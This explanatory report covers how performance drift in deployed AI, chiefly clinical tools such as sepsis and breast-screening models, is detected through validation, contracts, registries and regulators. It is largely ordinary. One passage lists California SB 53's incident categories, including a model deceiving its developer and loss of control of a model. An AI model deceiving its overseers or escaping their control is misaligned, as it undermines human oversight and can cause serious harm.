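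Before a model is first used, the bank or an outside firm it hires normally validates it by examining its design and the evidence from its development. Once the model is in use, the bank compares predictions with outcomes, such as predicted and actual loan defaults, and checks whether the bank's customers, products or markets have changed. If the errors exceed limits the bank has set, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them corrected.

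One remedy is an overlay, which adjusts the model's output without changing the model. Suppose a purchased score puts a group of borrowers' risk of default at 2%, but 3% of them default. The bank can price their loans as if the score were 3% until the vendor repairs the model. A deployer can thus correct some drift in a model it can't open. Raising or lowering all the scores by a fixed rule can restore calibration, but it leaves the borrowers in the same order, so the AUC does not change. If the model has become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones, the bank needs new information or a new model.

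The 2026 guidance is a weak rule with no enforceable standards. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which banks often access through another company's servers and which can change without the bank's involvement. Banks have only their general risk-management practices to guide them on these systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

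Banking shows that an organisation can take responsibility for a model whose workings it can't see, but hospitals differ from banks in two ways. A bank whose credit model underestimates risk loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to look for the error, whereas the harm from a missed sepsis case falls mainly on the patient. A bank with $30 billion in assets can also pay for independent validators, so the example of large banks doesn't answer the American Hospital Association's objection that rural hospitals lack the staff for such work.

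The EU also relies on financial regulation. Under Article 26, a bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met its duty to monitor a high-risk AI system.

### Testing a closed model from outside

A hospital usually can't inspect the model it has bought. It may not know which readings affect the score most, and so can't tell whether a new blood analyser is likely to matter. This makes it harder to diagnose a decline in performance, but is much less of a handicap in detecting one. The hospital can calculate sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and calibration from only the tool's outputs and the patients' outcomes.

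Outside testing can also narrow down the cause. The hospital could save the records and scores of 300 past patients and run the same records through the tool every month. Because the records don't change, a locked model should return the same scores each time, so a difference would suggest that someone has changed the model or the software around it. Rerunning old cases can't detect drift that comes from new patients. If the old scores stay the same while sensitivity among current patients falls, the hospital should look at its patients, its data feeds and its definition of sepsis.

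The test has practical limits. It will miss faults earlier in the data feed if the records were saved in the form the tool receives. Some tools built into records software may not accept old cases. A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when the model hasn't changed, so the hospital would have to ask each question many times and compare the spread of answers.

A second method is to run a simple, transparent score alongside the purchased tool, such as one based on temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count. SR 26-2 suggests comparison with other models as a practical option where a model's theory is hard to assess. If both scores get worse in the same month, a change in the patients or in the coding of sepsis is the more likely explanation. If only the purchased tool gets worse, the hospital has good grounds to call the developer. The hospital still can't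 repair the model, but it can tell the developer when performance declined and provide a short list of possible causes.

### Contract terms on changes and data

A deployer may also not know that the model has changed, which can make its measurements misleading. Suppose a hospital measures sensitivity every six months, and halfway through one period the developer installs an update that lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60%. If each half has the same number of cases, the hospital will calculate 70%, which describes neither version. If it knew the date of the update, it could calculate sensitivity separately for each version and see what caused the drop.

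The usual answer is to require notice in the contract. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 2* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that customers may ask vendors for notice of material changes to the model or its data sources. Some contracts also include a retraining window, a period within which the vendor must update or retrain the model after someone detects a material problem. Vendors may prefer to divide the duties by who controls each process, which is reasonable if the contract names the processes.

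A developer that looks at average performance could decide in good faith that an update is not "material", even if it improves the tool at 95 hospitals and makes it worse at five. A hospital would do better to ask for notice of every change to the model, with the date and the developer's test results, and decide which ones to check. The contract also needs to define what starts the retraining window, such as sensitivity falling below a minimum over a set number of cases, or the parties will argue about whether it has started. For a medical device, the contract should also cover what happens while the developer waits for a regulator's permission, including whether the hospital must keep paying for a tool it has switched off.

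Notice is of little use if the hospital can't access the tool's past scores. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest data use agreements should consider rights over model outputs and local performance data. For a sepsis tool, this means the hospital should be able to export every score and alert with its time and the model version, and keep them after the contract ends. The hospital should also be free to share its findings with other customers. A confidentiality clause that prevented this could leave 99 other hospitals to discover the same fault on their own.

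Many vendors build their products on another company's model, and a vendor can pass on only the notices it receives. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to require notification of changes and the right to approve subcontractors that process their data, and to have the vendor hold those subcontractors to the same obligations. The contract should also say who is responsible if the model supplier's terms conflict with the customer's requirements. The large AI labs vary in how much notice they give, and a hospital software company may have little power to get more.

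Hospitals differ in bargaining power. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) divides the management of bought AI into seven phases and puts contract negotiation two phases before ongoing monitoring. This order makes sense because a customer has the most influence before it signs. But CHAI's slides for community health centres, published by the New York State association CHCANYS, list "limited negotiating power" in vendor contracts among the centres' problems. A large hospital group may be able to insist on notice and data rights, while a small clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. If the tool accepts old cases, the clinic can still detect an update by rerunning a saved set every month.

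## The case for a regulator or a shared monitoring body

Suppose a hospital finds that its sepsis tool now catches 65% of cases instead of 80%. It can switch the tool off and complain to the developer, but it gains nothing by telling the other 99 hospitals that use the tool, and admitting that its doctors relied on a failing tool could bring lawsuits. The developer has more to lose, because some customers will cancel if it warns them all. If it deals only with the hospital that complained, it can fix the problem in the next update and the others may never find out.

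A body that collected results from all 100 hospitals would not depend on either party's willingness to publish bad news. It could also compare competing products, which a developer normally can't do, and so distinguish a bad update to one sepsis tool from a change in the patients that affects every such tool.

A regulator and a shared monitoring body would have different strengths. The regulator can compel developers to report and can take a product off the market, but it starts with almost no performance data. A registry run by a professional society or a nonprofit can get data from willing hospitals, but it can't force other hospitals to take part or order a developer to fix a product.

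### Drug safety as a model

The FDA already monitors medicines through both compulsory reports and its own surveillance. Drug companies must tell the agency within 15 days about any serious reaction not listed in the drug's labelling, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports are good at revealing rare and striking harms, such as liver failure in a healthy young patient. They are much worse at revealing an increase in something common, such as heart attacks among the elderly, because each doctor sees only a few cases and has no particular reason to suspect the drug.

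In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format and keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's coordinators send them all the same program, which might count the patients who started a drug and those who later had a bleed. The insurers and health systems run it and send back mostly summary figures.

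Dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010, shows what shared monitoring can add. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The drug might have been more dangerous than warfarin, the older alternative, or doctors might have been more likely to report bleeding with a new drug. A pilot version of Sentinel, the FDA's safety monitoring system, compared new users of the two drugs and did not find more bleeding with dabigatran. A later FDA study of older Medicare patients did find more bleeding in the gut, along with fewer strokes and deaths. The number of reports was a poor guide to the drug's relative risk, and the first analysis didn't settle the question.

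To do the same for AI, Sentinel would need a record of each score, alert, model version and diagnosis, and would have to analyse each hospital separately. Insurance records show which drug a patient collected and when, but not whether an algorithm analysed the patient's chart, which version it was or what it predicted. Pooling patients gives a better estimate of a drug's effect because the drug is the same chemical everywhere, but a pooled figure for a sepsis tool could hide a failure at a few hospitals.

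Surveillance of ordinary medical devices is less developed than surveillance of drugs. According to *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019), US practice relies on spontaneous reports and, increasingly, on registries, neither of which gives a complete picture. In 2016 the FDA began funding NESTcc, a coordinating centre for evidence on devices, which later chose the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to help build an active surveillance programme.

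The FDA has also paid private organisations for safety data. *ISMP Awarded FDA Contract to Support Medication Error Prevention*, from the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, describes a contract under which ECRI's Institute for Safe Medication Practices gives the agency anonymous reports of medication errors.

### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had also awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference in Las Vegas two weeks earlier. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help it develop a way of measuring devices over time, but that he gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

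*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group. ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. If data collection starts only after that, the first full year of data will not be complete until spring 2028.

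The system can detect a decline only if hospitals send diagnoses and the dates of updates along with the scores and alerts. Twelve months is long enough to catch a bad update but may be too short to catch a slow decline like that of the veterans' risk score, which happened over four years.

ECRI will have no enforcement power, and Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure. If ECRI finds that a tool is failing, it can publish its figures, and hospitals can stop buying the tool. Only the FDA can order a recall, and by law only when a device would probably cause serious harm or death. A moderate decline in a useful tool may not meet that test, so publication could be the main sanction.

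### Voluntary reports and the radiology registry

ECRI has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report an AI system's wrong output or unsafe behaviour for free and in confidence, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who submitted it. When it identifies a safety risk, it sends hazard reports to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. A hospital that worries about publicity can therefore warn others without being publicly named.

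The network still depends on somebody noticing an error. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly quality, safety and risk managers, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and is weak evidence of how common errors are, but people who can't tell whether they have seen an error are unlikely to report a gradual increase in errors.

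The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, collects an AI tool's results along with the radiologists' reports, checks how often they agree and lets a hospital compare its figures with those of other sites. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the tool's performance has changed. Since radiologists write a report on every scan anyway, using their reports solves much of the problem of obtaining ground truth.

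The radiologist's report is not an independent check, however, if the radiologist has already seen the AI's result. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed in the brain. The tool finds 80, and radiologists find those and 18 of the other 20. The registry would put the tool's sensitivity at 80 out of 98, or 82%. Later the tool finds only 65 of 100 such patients, and the radiologists, who have come to rely on it, find those and 20 of the other 35. The registry now puts sensitivity at 65 out of 85, or 76%. The tool's actual sensitivity has fallen by 15 percentage points, but the registry's figure has fallen by only about five. The registry could correct for this, at some expense, by having other radiologists reread a sample of scans without the AI's result.

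### Who must report what, and to whom

Developers and hospitals also have legal duties to report incidents.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting, for manufacturers | Manufacturer to the FDA | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
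| US device reporting, for hospitals | Hospital to the manufacturer and, for deaths, also to the FDA | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused | 10 working days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer to the national authority | A serious incident, or a significant increase in less serious ones | 15 days for a serious incident, 10 for a death |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system to the national authority | A serious incident, such as a death or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
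| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier AI model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days |

If the sepsis tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, it misses 35 of every 100 septic patients instead of 20. Nobody can say which 15 of the 35 it would have caught before. A doctor whose patient dies without an alert knows that the tool always missed some people, and has no obvious malfunction to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a tool that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease the patient turns out not to have. One such case doesn't show that the tool is badly calibrated, but it would be if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance had the disease. The FDA's system, however, takes reports about individual events.

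Concept drift can probably be reported to the FDA as a malfunction in some cases, although Babic and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to report it because it isn't an adverse event. The FDA's regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the labelling. If the labelled figure is 80% and the developer measures 65%, the developer would struggle to deny that the tool has malfunctioned, and a missed case of sepsis can contribute to a death. But the reporting rule doesn't require the developer to take that measurement. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions at all, so if a hospital measures the decline but can't connect it to a particular death or injury, any report is voluntary.

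The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closest to covering drift. It counts any deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and as a serious one if it might have led to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A gradual loss of sensitivity could qualify under either rule, even without an identifiable victim. However, manufacturers choose the statistical method in their own surveillance plans, so a manufacturer that chooses an insensitive method may never find an increase to report.

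Article 73 of the AI Act is narrower because it applies only when a system has led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm or a breach of rights. For medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, leaving deaths and injuries to the device rules. Article 73 would therefore not apply if the sepsis tool got worse for everyone, but it might if the tool got worse mainly for one ethnic group. It would probably not cover a hiring tool that ranked applicants increasingly at random either, since each rejected applicant might have been rejected anyway. Like Article 72, it has little to apply to until the rules on high-risk systems take effect in 2027 and 2028.

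California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most heavily trained AI models. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
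- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A chatbot that got worse at answering medical questions would not normally fall under any of these, even if it affected millions of users. That limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it means SB 53 does almost nothing about performance drift.

### AI devices in the FDA's adverse-event database

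The FDA publishes the reports it receives about devices in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. They state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their own counts don't support this, since the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

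Other counts are similarly low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events involving 36 devices, or 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched both MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and found no entry for 826 of 903 AI devices in either source.

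The recalls suggest that the databases miss many problems, although the devices with no report or notice may be safe. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 had no report or notice in the public databases that are supposed to reveal problems.

The reports that do exist are often hard to use. In the sample that Babic and colleagues studied, every report lacked the location of the event and 32% lacked its date, so a researcher could not check whether errors had become more common at one hospital or after an update. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to the reports themselves, neither death was related to the device. Other reports recorded a user's mistake, such as using expired glucose test strips, as a fault in the device.

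Even a large increase in reports is difficult to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, reported incidents involving a navigation system for sinus surgery rose from eight to 100 after its maker added AI. According to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the system's current owner replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. To judge whether the AI made surgery more dangerous, one would need to know how many operations used each version and how often things went wrong in similar operations without it.

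Clinicians also fail to report harm when they don't connect it with a device, don't know how to report it or work in places where people don't usually report such events, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. Better forms would help with some of these problems, but a doctor can't report a change in sensitivity that only a calculation over hundreds of patients would reveal.

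Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every quarter when their training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially. They accept that patients can change without the manufacturer knowing. Reporting each hospital's sensitivity figure every quarter would avoid this weakness because it would show the effect of a change even if nobody knew about the change.

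### New powers in Britain and the EU

In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use during 2026, and that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring. Britain's medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, the commission asked how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals.

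Yesil reports that draft guidance would limit five AI imaging tools for prostate cancer to a two-year trial in the NHS instead of full adoption. A time limit could change developers' incentives considerably. A developer with permanent approval may gain by not reporting a decline in performance, but one that must justify its product's continued use after two years needs good evidence, provided that the NHS treats missing data as a reason to refuse. The incentive would weaken once the tools won full adoption, unless the NHS set another review date.

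Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

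The AI Act lets the Commission test a general-purpose model only to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks such as large-scale threats to public safety. The Act does not require developers to keep a model as accurate as it was at launch. The Commission would therefore have no obvious reason to step in if a model became worse at summarising contracts, even though it has the technical means to run the same test every month and publish the scores.

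### Whether regulators have the data, staff and authority

The most basic objection to putting a regulator in charge is that regulators often can't say which AI products are on the market. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The UK's public register doesn't give device names. Approvals, adverse events and recalls usually sit in separate databases. In earlier work, the researchers had to find AI devices by starting with ones they already knew and searching for others with similar product codes.

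Regulators also often lack a good baseline for measuring decline. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 0.2% of the devices cleared by December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that there are no standard tools or datasets for monitoring AI after deployment. Developers and hospitals lack these too, which is a reason for regulators to start collecting data rather than leave the job to others.

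Staffing is harder to fix quickly. Tom's Hardware, again citing Reuters, reports that government cuts removed 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA division that works on imaging and diagnostic software. A contractor such as ECRI can do the analysis, but the FDA still needs people to judge the results. If each of the about 1,450 authorised AI devices were used at 50 hospitals and checked at each one every quarter, there would be 290,000 checks a year. If 1% of those raised a false alarm, someone would have to investigate 2,900 of them a year.

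It is also uncertain whether the FDA has the legal powers it needs to oversee AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office recommended in 2024 that the agency identify the changes in the law it needs to do so. Congress has since ordered the FDA to report on any new authority it would need to monitor the devices' performance and safety after deployment. Others say its current powers are enough.

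A harder problem is that the FDA mainly has power over manufacturers, while hospitals have the diagnoses. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has more influence over hospitals because it pays them. It already collects data on how hospitals treat samples of their sepsis patients. If it also asked whether an AI tool had flagged each of those patients, and which version the hospital was using, a public body could estimate sensitivity at many hospitals at modest extra cost. Measuring false alarms would require a separate sample of patients without sepsis.

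### Whether public monitoring would weaken private effort

If a public body watches for drift, hospitals and developers may decide that they no longer need to. Suppose, with invented figures, that undetected declines would cost a hospital $80,000 a year on average, and that the hospital could prevent this loss by spending $50,000 a year to monitor its own tools, so monitoring is worthwhile. If a public system would catch half of the declines in time anyway, the hospital's own monitoring would prevent only $40,000 in losses, which is less than it costs. The hospital would then stop monitoring, and half of the declines it used to catch would go undetected.

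If L is the expected loss, c the cost of private monitoring and q the share of declines that the public system catches, the hospital stops its own monitoring when (1 − q)L is less than c. With these figures, that happens once q exceeds 37.5%. A mediocre public system could therefore do more harm than a very good or very weak one.

The result changes if the public system relies on data that the hospital must prepare. Much of the cost of monitoring comes from matching alerts with diagnoses. A hospital that already does this for ECRI might be able to run its own checks for $10,000, and would then keep running them unless the public system caught more than 87.5% of declines. Public dashboards could also make developers more careful, because a decline hurts the developer more when customers can see it. There is little direct evidence for AI tools on whether this benefit would outweigh any reduction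 in hospitals' own checks, so a sensible scheme would track whether participating hospitals kept up those checks.

Small developers may worry more about the cost. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* warns that the growing burden of monitoring products after sale, along with other rules, may keep new companies out of the market and help the largest ones. Requiring each developer to build its own system would have that effect, since a company with three customers would pay about as much for the design as one with 300. A shared system would spread the design cost across the industry, and if developers paid in proportion to their sales, a new company would owe very little in its first year.

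## Who noticed when clinical AI systems got worse

The arguments for making the developer, the deployer or the regulator responsible each rest on an assumption about who would notice a decline. Researchers have documented several declines in clinical AI well enough to check those assumptions. Staff were using some of these tools on patients at the time. Researchers ran others on old records or silently alongside normal care, so the tools put no patients at risk, but doctors and nurses had no chance to notice the decline.

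### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital had two problems with Epic's sepsis model, and only one of them arose over time.

Nurses noticed the problem with one hospital's sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid admission, after nurses complained that there were too many. The hospital already had a committee that governed its clinical AI and could switch the model off. The committee's chair later co-wrote *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that describes the episode.

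Unnecessary alerts interrupt the people who receive them, so the nurses could tell without statistics that something had changed. It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the 953 daily alerts from before the pandemic would have come from 6,634 patients instead of 10,159, a rate of 14%. The actual number rose to 1,363 a day, and the additional 410 or so came from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model misjudged. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they could not tell how much each cause contributed.

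The letter plausibly attributes the false alerts to the changed meaning of fever, though the sicker mix of patients probably contributed too. Pausing the alerts made sense either way. As Wong and colleagues point out, even correct alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. The rise in alerts had not reversed when the counts ended, with 23% of patients triggering them in the sixth week. The increase varied more among the smaller hospitals, so a single decision for all 24 hospitals might have been wrong for some.

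Neither publication mentions Michigan warning Epic or other hospitals at the time. The letter appeared in July 2021, 15 months after the pause.

Epic's sepsis model also had a problem that predated the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. Nobody has published an earlier, better figure for Michigan, so the low AUC is evidence that the model transferred poorly to a new site, not that it drifted. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition, based only on billing codes, imprecise.

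Results from other hospitals fit this reading. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and reports an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

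Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions and many alerts were false, so the study recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

### Missing prompts for cancer patients at Penn

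It is much harder to notice that a tool is raising too few alerts. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines a model called Conversation Connect at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer centre. The model estimates the chance that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. Since January 2019 it has prompted clinicians to consider discussing future care with patients whose risk is at least 10%.

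Before the pandemic, the model failed to flag 41% of visits by patients who died within 180 days. That share rose to 57.5% between June and December 2020. Overall mortality, age and laboratory values were similar in both periods, so the patients had not become healthier.

The model was receiving less information. It uses 159 variables from the previous six months of a patient's record, and the share of visits with no laboratory test in that period rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The share of remote visits rose from almost none to 26.4%. Patients without tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with tests. Before the pandemic, a cancer patient without recent blood tests was presumably often doing well. During the pandemic, a very ill patient who stayed at home to avoid infection could get a low score because they had no recent tests.

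Missing tests probably don't explain the whole decline. The share of visits that the model flagged fell by 6.5 percentage points, from 34.7% to 28.2%. If it flagged almost nobody without tests, it must have flagged about 42% of visits with tests before the pandemic. Applying that rate to the smaller share of visits with tests later gives 32%, a fall of less than three points. This rough calculation suggests that something else also contributed, perhaps patients having some of their usual tests but skipping others.

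Of the four causes of drift, this case best fits a change in the data that reach the model. But it differs from a new records program because the hospital could not simply reverse the change.

An oncologist who gets no prompt cannot tell whether the patient is at low risk or the model has missed something. The usual summary statistics would not have helped much either, because according to the final version of *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), neither calibration nor the overall ranking of patients declined markedly. A monthly count of flagged visits would have been more useful, and would not have required waiting six months to see who died. The decline in performance lasted at least until the end of 2020, when the data stop. The researchers posted their first version in March 2022, about two years after the decline began.

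### Risk scores for US veterans

People may not notice when a model overstates everyone's risk. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis at Vanderbilt University, compared seven statistical and machine-learning methods on the records of US veterans' hospitals. Davis and colleagues used admissions from 2003 to train models that predict kidney injury in hospital, then tested them on later admissions up to 2012. According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed at about 0.75 throughout, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

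The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, while patients became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. Some of those changes would probably have raised the models' risk estimates, so the predictions may have been rising while the true rate fell. Davis found that overestimation increased as event rates declined, which points to a change in the mix of cases. Concept drift also played a part, because some models drifted more than others and those differences coincided with changes in the link between the inputs and kidney injury. These were research models, so no doctor had a chance to notice the problem.

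A larger example comes from EuroSCORE, an older kind of risk score that predicts deaths in hospital after cardiac surgery. At the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. A hospital with average results would by then have appeared to save 63% of the patients the score predicted would die, so surgeons would have had little reason to complain about the score.

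The Veterans Health Administration (VA) applies its own risk score to more than five million people. The score's predictive value fell over four years, largely because hospitalisation and death became rarer. Kolla and colleagues estimate that it produced 18,288 more false positives at the end than at the start. They also found that its risk estimates were wrong for the patients at highest risk, although its AUC was stable.

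The four-year comparison makes the decline look more gradual than it was. The VA introduced this version of the score in January 2019, and the researchers recalculated the earlier years with the same formula. Predictive value was about 18% for scores from December 2016 and December 2018, 15.7% for those from December 2019 and 14.3% for those from December 2020. Most of the fall came between 2018 and 2019. Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the pandemic, but they checked the December 2019 scores against events up to March 2020, when Covid was only starting to disrupt American hospitals. Neither of their two shorter comparison periods covers the drop from 2018 to 2019. The pandemic probably explains the later decline better than the earlier one.

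The drift is still best classified as a change in the cases. Nineteen of the score's inputs shifted, including telephone consultations, office visits and hospital stays. But when the researchers retrained the model without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift, it drifted just as much.

The managers who relied on the score would have struggled to see any of this. Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. In the researchers' version of that measure, the share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, even though the proportion of those palliative care patients who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

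### Mammography machines and breast-screening AI

In north-east Scotland, researchers tested a commercial breast-screening tool on the mammograms of about 56,000 women who had attended between 2016 and 2019. At the developer's standard threshold, the tool would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, while the clinic had recalled 5%. This was poor transfer, since nobody had previously evaluated the tool on images from that model of mammography machine.

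The developer then used local data to set a new threshold, and the researchers found a separate problem. The tool would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in the months before a software update to the mammography machines, and between 24% and 39% after it. The AI had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed roughly the same.

The evidence that the update caused the jump is unusually good, because four machines received the update at different times and the jump on each coincided with its own update. A change in the women attending could hardly have produced that pattern. The researchers identified the update from technical information stored with each image. Rotalinti and colleagues class the episode as a change in the method of measurement, a kind of cause that a hospital or its equipment supplier controls.

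Both parties had to contribute to the repair. The developer set one threshold for images from before the update and another for images from after it, which brought the recall rate down to 13%. This required more than 16,000 local screens, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and then another 35 cancer cases because the first set included so few from the updated machines. A small clinic might need years to collect that many.

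Google's system had a similar problem in London in 2023, and the people running it found out much sooner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers ran the system silently at 12 screening sites belonging to two services, with a threshold they had set using images from 2016. After about two weeks, they reviewed the first results and found the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They changed the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

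The earlier images included some from the same two services, so this was drift between data collection and launch. The system ranked women just as accurately as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so only the threshold had become unsuitable. Kelly and colleagues don't isolate the cause, and the human readers' results had also shifted, so the women may have changed as well as the equipment. The machines are a plausible cause, however. In the older images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The Scottish clinic also used the Selenia Dimensions. Two companies' tools thus had trouble with the same model of machine, and neither company could have learned this from its own product alone.

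Google and the hospitals caught the problem quickly because they had planned to check recall rates and could compare the AI's rate with a human reader's on the same mammograms. A rise in missed cancers would have been much harder to notice, because the 9,266 women in the London study had only 73 cancers between them and the results varied a great deal from week to week.

### Four tools that nobody corrected

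*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. One predicted sepsis, one predicted general deterioration in hospital patients, one supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and one estimated risk from scans. The models and their thresholds stayed the same throughout.

All four became less well calibrated. Kopanitsa measured this with the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so they overstate the risk for patients with high scores and understate it for patients with low scores. The sepsis tool's slope was 0.99 before launch, 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. Its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 and then 0.75, so anyone watching only the AUC would have seen little wrong in the first six months.

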